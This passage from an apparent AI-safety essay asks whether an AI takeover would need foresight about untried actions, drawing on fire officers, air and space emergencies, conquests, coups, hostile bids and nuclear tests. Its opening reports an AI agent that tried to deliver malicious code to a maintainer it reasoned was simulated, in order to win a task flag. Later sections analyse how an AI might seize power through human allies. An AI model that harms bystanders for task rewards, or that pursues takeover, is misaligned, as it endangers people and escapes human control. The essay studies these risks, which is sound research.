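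This looks a lot like a rat that refuses the pellets but keeps pressing the lever. In both cases, knowledge of the result was intact but didn't affect behavior. It also fits that, across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence for this hadn't improved.

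But the model was working for the flag, and harming the maintainer didn't make the flag worth any less. An agent acting for results would also have continued if it cared about the flag and gave little weight to bystanders. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. When it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. If that reasoning is a fair guide, the model was mostly responding to whether the method could work when it gave up.

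Järviniemi and colleagues prefer a third explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning." The model gave bad arguments. For instance, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but say this is hard to establish.

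When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still alarming in a model that is supposed to follow instructions, but a habit that ignores results would not obviously change because of a sentence in a summary. On balance, the incident is better evidence that the model undervalued harm to others than that it acted from habit.

### Making the flag worthless

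Neither experiment took away the value of the result the agent was working for, which is the defining step of a devaluation test. Researchers could do this in the replay by stating in the summary that the flag no longer earns credit. An agent working for the flag should then abandon the attack, while one acting from habit should continue, even though it can say when asked that the flag is worthless.

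A language model may, however, take such a statement as an order to stop. A better design would follow Adams and Dickinson more closely and give the agent two permitted tasks, each earning a different kind of credit. The researchers would make one kind worthless without telling the agent to stop doing anything, and check whether it switches to the other task. They could repeat this with versions of the model from early and late in training, as Højmark and colleagues did, and with and without written reasoning.

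To test step 2 itself, researchers would also need to vary how familiar the tasks are. If agents ignored the lost value only in tasks they had practiced heavily, they would resemble the rats that start hesitating again when the maze changes, and "habits" would be the wrong word for what guides them in unfamiliar tasks. If they ignored it in unfamiliar tasks too, the skeptic's description would fit. Researchers should then swap which task earns which credit, as the experimenter swapped the boxes of food and water, because an agent could adjust to the lost value and still be unable to work out what its actions now lead to.

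## How experts act in emergencies nobody has met before

In step 3, the skeptic claims that an agent in a new situation has to predict what untried actions will do. Firefighters and pilots sometimes face emergencies that nobody trained them for, and some have acted well within seconds, with little time to predict anything. If experience alone guided them, step 3 is too strong, and learned responses may work in more new situations than the skeptic thinks.

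### Acting on the first good idea

The psychologist Gary Klein set out to study how fire officers choose between options. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first chief he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions" and said he just followed procedure, though nobody had written that procedure down.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) proposed an explanation called *recognition-primed decision making*. An experienced person recognizes a situation as a familiar kind, which brings to mind a plausible action and some expectations about what should happen next. If the action seems good enough, the person takes it without listing alternatives.

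Later versions of the model have three levels, depending on what is unclear.

1. *Simple match.* Both the situation and the response are familiar. At an ordinary house fire, the officer sends a hose crew in to attack the source and drive the fire out of the house.
2. *Diagnosis.* The person has to work out what kind of situation this is. At a plastics factory, an officer expected the smoke to turn white within a minute if his hoses were hitting the source. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.
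3. *Simulation of a single option.* The situation is clear, but the person isn't sure the response will work. He imagines carrying it out, and changes or drops it if he foresees a problem.

One officer had to rescue a semiconscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign, and he settled on a method in less than a minute. He imagined fitting the standard harness but rejected it because turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons and couldn't think of a simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders, and sent for one.

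The officer never compared two options side by side, but he did use counterfactual simulation. He failed to foresee that the slender woman would slip through her ladder belt, which was made to fit firefighters in heavy coats. Luckily, she landed in the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The model therefore partly supports the skeptic, since it includes simulation as a check for cases where the usual response may fail.

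### What the fire officers remembered

Klein and his coauthors interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. They divided the incidents into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else.

| How the officer acted | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a typical case | 127 | 81.4% |
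| Compared options | 18 | 11.5% |
| Had to invent a response | 11 | 7.1% |

The table shows that officers rarely compared options, but it doesn't show how often they predicted results. An officer who thought of the standard response and briefly imagined it working could be counted in the top row. We can't tell in how many of the 127 cases this happened, so the study doesn't show that people make four in five decisions without foresight.

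The figures also depend on memory, and four of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier. Officers seldom felt that they had chosen anything, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest alternatives before they could count a decision point. The interviewers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model. However, they picked hard incidents and looked for deliberate comparisons first, and both choices should have turned up more comparisons than a sample of routine fires would.

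### When to trust a hunch

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The surroundings must be regular, meaning that signs the expert can notice are stably related to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had expected to disagree about experts, but they agreed on both conditions.

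Firefighting mostly meets both conditions: the surroundings are regular, and firefighters get enough practice to learn from them. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first, and experienced forecasters do no better at it than people who read newspapers. A fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding doesn't meet the second, because steel and flames follow the same physical laws as always but no firefighter has seen enough such fires to learn from them. Regular surroundings can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, since good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing a win.

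A plan that nobody has carried out can't meet the second condition as a whole, because nobody has had feedback on it, but parts of it may. A negotiator who has closed hundreds of deals may be right to trust her sense that the other side is bluffing, but she has no such basis for feeling that a new kind of merger will last. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, so she can't decide which feeling to trust by how strong it is. They recommend a "premortem," in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone writes down why.

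The two conditions also suggest that simulation is most useful when the surroundings are regular and only practice is missing, because a good model can make up for that lack. An engineer might calculate how long the skyscraper's steel will hold, even though no firefighter could sense it. Three famous emergencies were mostly of this kind, with ordinary physics and people who had never practiced for them. If the surroundings are irregular, careful prediction will fail along with intuition.

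### An airliner without controls

On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the airplane. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) that the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had considered this so unlikely that they had no procedure for it. The closest exercise in the crew's training was the loss of two of the three systems.

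Much of what the crew did relied on recognition. They ran the checklist for a failed engine, declared an emergency and pooled their ideas, as United had trained them to do. But the airplane was rolling to the right, and the controls had no effect. The captain, Al Haynes, cut power on the left engine and raised it on the right, and the wing slowly came up. The New Neo's *Remembering United Flight 232* quotes Haynes as writing that he didn't have "the foggiest idea" how they thought of it and didn't know what to expect. If he remembered correctly, they were trying something without knowing whether it would work. But pilots learn that uneven thrust turns an airplane, so recognition may have suggested the idea without his noticing.

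The crew then spent about 40 minutes learning to fly with two throttles. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor who was traveling as a passenger, worked them for the last half hour. Haynes (1991), in *The Crash of United Flight 232*, said that the men in the cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them but had spent "not one minute" practicing this. Other accounts say that Fitch had looked into the problem after a Japan Air Lines 747 lost its hydraulics in 1985. That crew also tried to steer with the engines, and more than 500 people died. High above the ground, a wrong guess usually lost the United crew only some altitude, so they could risk small trials.

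Old habits got in the crew's way. The airplane kept climbing and sinking in a slow cycle. To stop this, the crew had to add power when the nose dropped and the speed rose, and cut power when the nose rose and the airplane slowed towards a stall, the opposite of what pilots normally do. Both pilots also kept pulling on their control yokes, though they were reasonably sure it accomplished nothing. Haynes said it was extremely difficult to let go after almost 40 years of flying. This resembles the rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted, except that the pilots' action had stopped working.

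Trial and error failed near the ground. A change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so in the last half minute the crew couldn't try something and correct it. They would have had to predict what each change would do. About 100 feet up, the nose and the right wing dropped, and the airplane hit the runway at Sioux City and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

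The NTSB later put airline captains, instructors and test pilots in a simulator with the same damage. They could control speed, direction or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event," and the agency concluded that training for it wouldn't have helped. Haynes gave a lot of the credit to luck.

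The simulator sessions did produce written advice for other crews, such as rehearsing an approach at a safe altitude and aiming at the far end of the runway. AVweb's *Al Haynes* mentions that NASA also landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, using only the engines for control. In those 1995 landings, a computer adjusted the thrust using rules that engineers had derived in advance from how the airplane responds. Their model of the airplane allowed more precise control than skilled pilots could achieve by hand.

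### A fire lit to escape a fire

In August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote areas) landed near a forest fire at Mann Gulch in Montana, where a local fire guard joined them. The fire crossed the gulch below them and came up through dry grass faster than they could run. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit the grass in front of him, stepped into the burned patch, called his men to join him and lay down. None of them did. The main fire passed around Dodge, and he survived. Two of the men escaped through a gap in the rocks above, and the other 13 died.

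Dodge's earlier orders, to turn back and then to drop the heavy tools, came from experience. He could not have arrived at the escape fire by trial and error, because he had no second attempt. He told investigators that nobody had taught him the method and that it had seemed logical. The simulation behind it could have been very short, because fire needs fuel and can't burn where the grass has already burned. Prairie settlers had used the same method in the nineteenth century, and Dodge may have heard of it and forgotten. If he had never heard of it, he predicted the result of an action that was new to him from a single fact that every firefighter knows.

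His men knew that too, but they had seconds to make sense of a foreman who was setting fire to the grass in their path, and they had learned from experience to run. This is a serious problem for unprecedented plans that depend on other people, because helpers who judge by recognition will see a new action as a mistake. They won't benefit from the planner's foresight unless they trust him or have heard the idea before.

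### A lifeboat that engineers had already imagined

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 while the spacecraft was flying to the Moon. The command module, the only part of the spacecraft that could bring the three astronauts back through the atmosphere, began to lose power and oxygen. The crew moved into the lunar module, which was designed to support two men for about two days and now had to support three for about four.

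NASA had partly anticipated the Apollo 13 emergency. Its engineers had considered using the lunar module as a lifeboat since the early 1960s, and the crew of Apollo 9 had tested the module's engine with the two craft joined. During a rehearsal for Apollo 10, instructors disabled the command module's power near the Moon, and the flight controllers failed to get the lunar module running in time to save the simulated crew. Some of them then worked out lifeboat procedures in case it ever happened. In 1970 the controllers could adapt those procedures, so they were partly recognizing a case they knew only from simulation.

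They handled other problems by testing solutions on the ground. The command module's square air filters didn't fit the lunar module's round openings, so engineers in Houston built an adapter from materials the crew had on board, including plastic bags, cardboard and tape. They tested it before anyone read the instructions to the astronauts. Controllers also had to restart the cold command module using very little battery power, so they wrote a new startup sequence in about three days. The astronaut Ken Mattingly tried it in a simulator, where a mistake would harm nobody, before the crew made their only attempt. Controllers planned the route home by calculating the effect of each engine firing beforehand.

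All three astronauts survived. People in Houston had supplied most of the foresight, some of it years earlier. The astronauts carried out many of the crucial steps by following instructions, so an observer who saw only the cabin might have concluded that discipline and training were enough.

### Where skilled habit stops

One fire in Klein's study shows what happens when experts don't recognize the situation. A tank ruptured at an oil pumping station in winter, and the oil burned with flames more than 50 feet high. The chiefs of the six small-town fire departments that responded had "no prototypes for action." They made no progress for two days, spent the third planning, and then brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw immediately what to do. The fire took a week to contain. Recognition accounted for 10 of the fire's 22 decision points (45%), compared with 117 of 134 (87%)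 in all the other incidents. Some of the difference may be due to several departments having to agree on everything, but the consultants worked in the same conditions, and they mainly added experience.

An expert may notice that something is wrong even when the situation matches no earlier case. One fire officer was spraying what he took for the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source was in the basement. Retreat is a familiar response that works against many unknown dangers. It is much less useful to someone trying to complete an ambitious plan, who needs to know what to do instead.

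Step 3 therefore doesn't hold for every new situation. People often act well in an emergency that is new as a whole, provided a familiar response still works. When the controls stopped working or the fire outran the men, somebody had to experiment or predict, and experiments were no help once only one attempt remained. But the predictions people needed were often narrow. Dodge had to foresee only that the fire would not burn the same grass twice, not how the whole fire would develop.

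## Whether conquests, coups and corporate takeovers were new in their parts

An AI that tried to seize power would choose its undertaking and could prepare for it, unlike Dodge and the United crew, who did not choose their emergencies. Conquerors, coup plotters and corporate raiders are therefore closer comparisons. Step 1 of the skeptic's argument works only if a takeover is new in its parts, or in how they affect one another. We can learn from history how much was new in human attempts that looked unprecedented at the time, though not what an AI takeover would contain.

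### Cortés and the Caribbean routine

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. Two years later, he and a far larger army of indigenous allies captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire. No European had conquered so large a state in the Americas.

The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the conquistadors' methods were routine. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands since the 1490s and had settled on procedures that included claiming legal authority, finding interpreters and local allies, terrifying people with public violence and capturing the local ruler. Cortés had lived in the Caribbean since 1504 and had helped to conquer Cuba. Winter recounts in *Conquest* that the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas described massacres in Cuba as well as in Mexico and Peru.

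| Step | Precedent Cortés knew | What he still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Break with his patron and claim authority from the king | Other captains had appealed to the crown over their patrons' heads | Whether the king would forgive him |
| Find allies | Spaniards had used local allies in the Canaries and the Caribbean | Which peoples would turn against the Aztecs |
| Seize the ruler | Spaniards had captured chiefs on Hispaniola | Whether an empire would obey a captive |
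| Take the capital | European sieges | How to fight for a huge city on an island in a lake |

Cortés got some of these judgments right. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him at first and then became his most important allies. But in 1520, while he was away, his deputy massacred people at a festival in the Aztec capital. The city rose against the Spaniards, who lost hundreds of men as they fled. Cortés could try again only because Tlaxcala took him in.

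Restall later doubted one of the steps. Cortés told the king that he had taken the emperor Moctezuma prisoner within days of arriving, but Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that he hadn't. If Cortés invented the capture, his claim is still evidence of precedent, because it suggests what he thought a competent conqueror was supposed to do.

Francisco Pizarro had Cortés's example when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. He couldn't read, so he must have heard about it from other people. He had also spent years in Panama, where Spaniards regularly seized chiefs, so he may have been following that custom as much as Cortés's example. Two earlier voyages along the coast had served as small trials, and he learned from them that a rich state lay to the south. But he had 168 men, and Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Pizarro couldn't know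 from any precedent whether that army would fight. His relative Pedro Pizarro, who was there, wrote that many of the Spaniards wet themselves in terror while they waited.

### The conquistadors as a model for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, rejects as simplistic a model of military takeover in which a group can take over the world only if it starts with, or quickly gains, more power than everybody else combined. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on his essays about these conquests, he offers Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as counterexamples. Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

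Kokotajlo grants that the conquerors had better technology but doesn't think it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and their victims had never faced it.

This explanation fits Restall's account and supports the critics' claim that the parts were familiar. It is less helpful for an AI, which would have no experience of takeovers. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that, but the skeptic and the critics disagree about whether intelligence can replace experience.

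Many readers have objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo answers that it didn't help Albuquerque, and that even a tenth of the Aztec or Inca population would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. One critic replies that a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people barely functions. The timing supports Kokotajlo, since smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had first entered the capital, and most of the population loss came over the following century. But smallpox also killed Moctezuma's successor before the final siege, and in Peru an earlier epidemic may have killed the emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that disease had mattered in Peru mostly by reducing the number of troops and helping to start that war. He says reading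 them did not change his overall opinion.

The objection about allies seems more serious to me than the one about disease, if the question is how small a force can win.

Well over nine-tenths of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan was indigenous, and for the Tlaxcalans, the Spanish were helping in a war against an old enemy. Describing the conquest as 500 men against an empire therefore gets the sides wrong. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy contributed much to the victory and concludes that an AI might also win through human allies. The main skill would then be a familiar one, but the outcome would depend on what those allies believed about the AI.

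Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the winners. He argues that three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and he sees few failures to set against them. But many expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Hernando de Soto's failure is the most instructive because he had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca. From 1539 he led more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States, seizing one chief after another. One of them, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush. De Soto died in 1542, and only about half of his men got out. He was highly experienced and followed the usual procedure, but the region was divided into many chiefdoms, so no single captive could give him control of it.

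### Coups that follow a script

Military coups have far more precedents than conquests of empires. Plotters recruit people inside the state, try to remove the leader and announce a new government. According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), the announcements in Africa since 2020 have "followed the same script," with soldiers promising to clean up corruption.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced a widely used dataset of coup attempts, defined as illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove a sitting leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes* finds 491 attempts in the data for 1950 to 2023, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. The success rate was similar in the 2015 version, which had 236 successes and 238 failures. Powell and Thyne still update the data and announced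 in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming, so the totals may change.

Coups are a familiar kind of act, yet half of them fail. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle or an election. In such a game, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing." Suppose that each of 100 officers wants to be on the winning side, and that the side with the most officers wins. The coup succeeds if they all expect it to, because they all join it, but the same officers with the same weapons defeat it if they all expect it to fail.

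In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarizes Singh's account of how Yeltsin's side convinced people that officers and soldiers were abandoning the coup. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were sympathetic to a revolt until the emperor ordered them to put it down, and his authority decided the outcome. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases are consistent with the idea that expectations matter, but they show that expectations depend on local beliefs and technology,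 which plotters can't learn from a list of earlier coups.

Three coup attempts in late 2025 show how much the outcome can vary. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) describes how an army unit in Madagascar took power after joining mass protests, and how senior officers in Guinea-Bissau detained the president just before the election results were due. In Benin, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed the president, but the government was back in full control a day later, allAfrica reported.

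The 50% is also a poor measure of how hard coups are, because plotters choose when to act. Let p be the chance of success, B the value of succeeding and C the cost of failing. Acting is worthwhile if

> p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C).

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk, so their success rate reflects the risks they accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. Plotters who fear failure as much as they want success need at least a 50% chance of succeeding, and those who fear it three times as much need at least 75%. An AI with different fears, or more patience, might have a very different success rate.

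Coup statistics also apply poorly to AI because coup plotters already hold positions in the state. Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. An AI has no rank, although it might help people who have it.

### How the hostile bid became respectable

In a tender offer, a bidder publicly offers to buy a company's shares from its shareholders at a set price. The offer is hostile if the company's board opposes it. In July 1974 Inco, a Canadian nickel producer, made a hostile offer for ESB, an American battery maker. *4th wave 1981 1989* (2011), a blog history of mergers, calls this the first hostile takeover.

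The methods used in corporate takeovers were not new. Armour and Cheffins, in *The Origins of the Market for Corporate Control*, found 82 attempts between 1900 and 1949 to gain control of American companies by buying shares on the open market against the board's wishes. They trace offers to exchange shares back to 1901 and cash tender offers back to at least 1944. In Britain, the government had privately accepted hostile takeovers as legitimate by 1954, according to *The Dawn of Shareholder Value* (2025).

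Inco had precedents for choosing a target, offering more than the market price and bypassing the board to appeal to shareholders. Its bid was new because Inco was a large, established firm advised by Morgan Stanley, one of the most prestigious investment banks. Such banks had mostly avoided hostile bids. According to Euromoney, John Weinberg of Goldman Sachs resisted advising hostile bidders. Morgan Stanley had to judge whether the bid would offend its other clients, and Inco had to judge whether ESB would find a rescuer.

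ESB did find one in United Aircraft, whose rival offer forced Inco to raise its bid from $28 to $41 a share to win. The next year United, now called United Technologies, made its own hostile bid for Otis Elevator and won. Inco's prominent example had been enough to make respectable companies willing to attempt hostile takeovers.

Expectations mattered here too. When Kennecott, a copper company, bought Carborundum a few years later, one of its bankers told Time that once the public knows a company is fighting off a bid, the company "inevitably has to be sold." Shareholders who believe this will sell to the highest bidder, which helps make it true. But "inevitably" was too strong, since a study by the bank Kidder Peabody, in The Lipton Archive's *Takeovers* (1983), lists 38 large hostile cash offers that companies defeated between 1973 and 1982, before the poison pill gave boards a stronger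 defense.

Inco knew how to buy a company but was less successful at predicting what the purchase would do for it. Its leaders wanted acquisitions that would offset the swings in metal earnings, and they bought the battery maker ESB. *Inco Case Study* (De Place Filippini and Martin, 2009) reports that a worldwide slump hurt Inco's earnings the next year anyway. Inco sold off ESB's businesses in the early 1980s.

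### Pearl Harbor

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, was the largest carrier attack yet attempted. Its planners studied precedents, ran simulations and held trials. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes from a single carrier had disabled three Italian battleships in the harbor at Taranto, and Japanese officers studied the results. In September 1941 the navy war-gamed the attack on a table in Tokyo. In the first run, the defenders spotted the fleet and the umpires ruled that it had lost two carriers, so the planners changed the approach. Pilots then rehearsed for weeks over a Japanese bay.

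| Step | What the planners relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the Pacific unseen | War games and practice at refueling | Succeeded |
| Hit ships in a shallow harbor | Taranto, modified torpedoes and rehearsals | Succeeded |
| Open a war by surprise | Japan's attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904 | Succeeded |
| Get the enemy to accept a limited war | Russia's negotiated peace with Japan in 1905 | Failed |

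The attack killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbor, though six eventually returned to service. Admiral Yamamoto, who had conceived the attack, doubted that Japan could win a long war but hoped a heavy blow would break American morale. Congress declared war the next day with one vote against.

The planners had tested the military steps repeatedly, but they couldn't rehearse the American public's response, and the naval war games didn't include it. Young officials at Japan's Total War Research Institute did simulate the longer war that summer. They formed a mock cabinet and concluded that Japan would lose to the United States. Hideki Tojo, then the army minister, reportedly answered that Japan hadn't expected to beat Russia either. He trusted an inspiring precedent over a fairly good prediction. Qian and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI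 agents that gained little from having a perfect simulator.

### Forgotten failures and human foresight

Coup researchers have done the most to correct for the written record's bias towards successes. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% of attempts that went ahead, or 41% if conspiracies are included. Counting plots that collapsed undetected would lower it further. There is no comparable list for conquests. The failures of de Soto and Narváez show that the true success rate was lower than the well-known stories suggest, but we can't work out from them how much lower.

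Even complete historical records couldn't show that familiar parts are enough without foresight, because everyone involved could imagine what might happen. Cortés may have chosen the Tlaxcalans as allies because he followed custom, because he thought through what they wanted, or both. The critics can fairly use these cases against step 1, since most of what the actors did had precedents they knew. They can't use them in the same way against step 3, because a person who borrows a procedure can still notice when it doesn't fit, while an AI that has learned it from books might not.

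The skeptic can point out that the new parts were mostly in how people reacted. Cortés's men misjudged how a city would react to a massacre, de Soto misjudged a captive, and Japan's leaders misjudged a whole country. Ships, weapons and share prices caused far fewer surprises than people did. If an AI takeover followed the same pattern, the AI could find nearly all of its methods in the historical record and still have to predict how people would respond to an opponent they had never faced.

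## How first-of-a-kind projects succeeded on the first attempt

Japan's planners couldn't rehearse how Americans would react to Pearl Harbor. Engineers have an easier problem, because uranium and Martian air don't change their behavior in response to a plan. But some engineers have had to make something new work the first time, with no chance to repair it. If they succeeded by predicting the results of actions nobody had tried, step 3 of the skeptic's argument fits planned projects better than it fits emergencies.

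### Two bombs and one test

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, produced two designs. Little Boy, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. Nobody had exploded a complete Little Boy before then. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, used explosives to squeeze plutonium, a method called implosion. Scientists had exploded an implosion device in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima, in the Trinity test.

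A full test of Little Boy would have used up all the purified uranium-235 then available, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023). In *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (2020), the laboratory's historian, Carr, writes that scientists tested every component and that earlier experiments had proved an explosive reaction would occur. He calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty", which is too strong because no calculation can rule out a faulty fuse. But all the scientists still had to predict was how two well-studied pieces of metal would behave once they came together.

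Los Alamos had also expected a gun-type plutonium bomb to work. In 1944, measurements on small samples of plutonium from a reactor showed that the chain reaction would start too early. The laboratory still had time to change the plan, and it switched to implosion.

Implosion was more complicated, and tests of its components left more doubt about whether the whole bomb would work. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed Trinity, wrote in 1945 that nobody wanted the first trial to be over enemy territory. A failure there, unlike one in a private test, would have given away the surprise and might have let the enemy recover the plutonium.

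### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to keep itself going, it might spread around the world. Nobody could test this by setting off a bomb, because everyone would have died if the fusion had spread.

Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, as Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller argument in a 1946 paper, a year after Trinity. They compared two quantities at each temperature:

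> safety factor = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion.

While this factor is above 1, the heated air loses energy faster than it gains it, and the reaction dies out. The physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a very high rate. Even then, the factor fell only to about 1.6, according to a summary quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

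This is counterfactual simulation without a trial to check it against. The physicists only had to show that the losses would exceed the gains, so they didn't need an accurate prediction and could use pessimistic guesses for what they didn't know. They still admitted that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that even igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains, and a bomb more than a million times as powerful as the largest the United States has tested.

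### Rehearsing everything but the landing

Before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, earlier crews had flown nearly every other part of the trip. Apollo 8 had orbited the Moon, and Apollo 10 had taken a lunar module to within about nine miles of the surface. Robotic landers had shown that the ground would support a spacecraft. Only the final descent, the landing and the takeoff from the surface were untried, but astronauts and flight controllers had practiced them in simulators.

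In one simulation, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 launched, a computer alarm led the controllers to abandon a landing unnecessarily. They made a list of the alarms that didn't require abandoning the landing. When the computer raised a similar alarm during the real descent, they quickly told the crew to continue. Neil Armstrong then saw that the computer was taking them towards a field of boulders, so he flew past it and landed with less than a minute of fuel left. Nobody had predicted those boulders, but the planners had provided spare fuel and a pilot who could steer.

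Neil Armstrong later said he had expected a 90% chance of getting home from Apollo 11 but only a 50% chance of landing on that attempt. The chance of getting home could be so much higher because, for most of the descent, the crew could abandon the landing and return to orbit.

When the Curiosity rover reached Mars in August 2012, nobody on Earth could help it land, because radio signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth and the whole descent took about seven. The rover weighed about a ton, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. A heat shield and a parachute slowed it first, and then a hovering rocket stage, the "sky crane", lowered it to the ground on cords.

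Engineers couldn't test the Curiosity rover's complete Mars landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air about a hundred times denser. They tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the radar on aircraft and practiced lowering the rover indoors. They combined these pieces in computer simulations of the whole descent, which they ran thousands of times with different winds and air densities. Curiosity landed safely, and the Perseverance rover used the same landing method in 2021.

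In such simulations, engineers vary only the factors they think of, and only within the ranges they expect. In 2016 the European lander Schiaparelli swung more violently under its parachute than its designers' model had predicted. The motion overloaded a sensor, and the computer calculated that the lander was already below ground. It released the parachute more than two miles up, and the lander crashed.

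### A bomb more than twice as strong as predicted

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The usual explanation for Castle Bravo's unexpectedly high yield, repeated in *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014), is that the fuel contained two kinds of lithium and the designers wrongly assumed that only one would react. But *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls this explanation false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos showed that the neglected kind, lithium-7, added little to the yield, and a check at Livermore gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials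 under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

Specialists with far better computers still can't say which part of the Bravo prediction was wrong, so the designers' mistake was more than a single missing reaction that a more careful checklist might have caught. An error of this size would also have exceeded the margin of 1.6 in the atmosphere calculation. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1.6 already included deliberately pessimistic assumptions, while the Bravo figure was a best estimate.

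Bravo's planners had drawn the wrong lesson from an earlier, successful full-scale test because its monitors hadn't measured most of the fallout. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the first full hydrogen bomb test, Ivy Mike in 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons against a prediction of 10. Mike's planners had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll, but the monitors measured surprisingly little fallout. That helped persuade the planners of the next tests, including Bravo, that they could leave people on the nearby atolls. Wellerstein explains that the monitors had mapped Mike's fallout only upwind, while most of it blew the other way over open sea. Bravo's fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died.

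### How often new rockets fail

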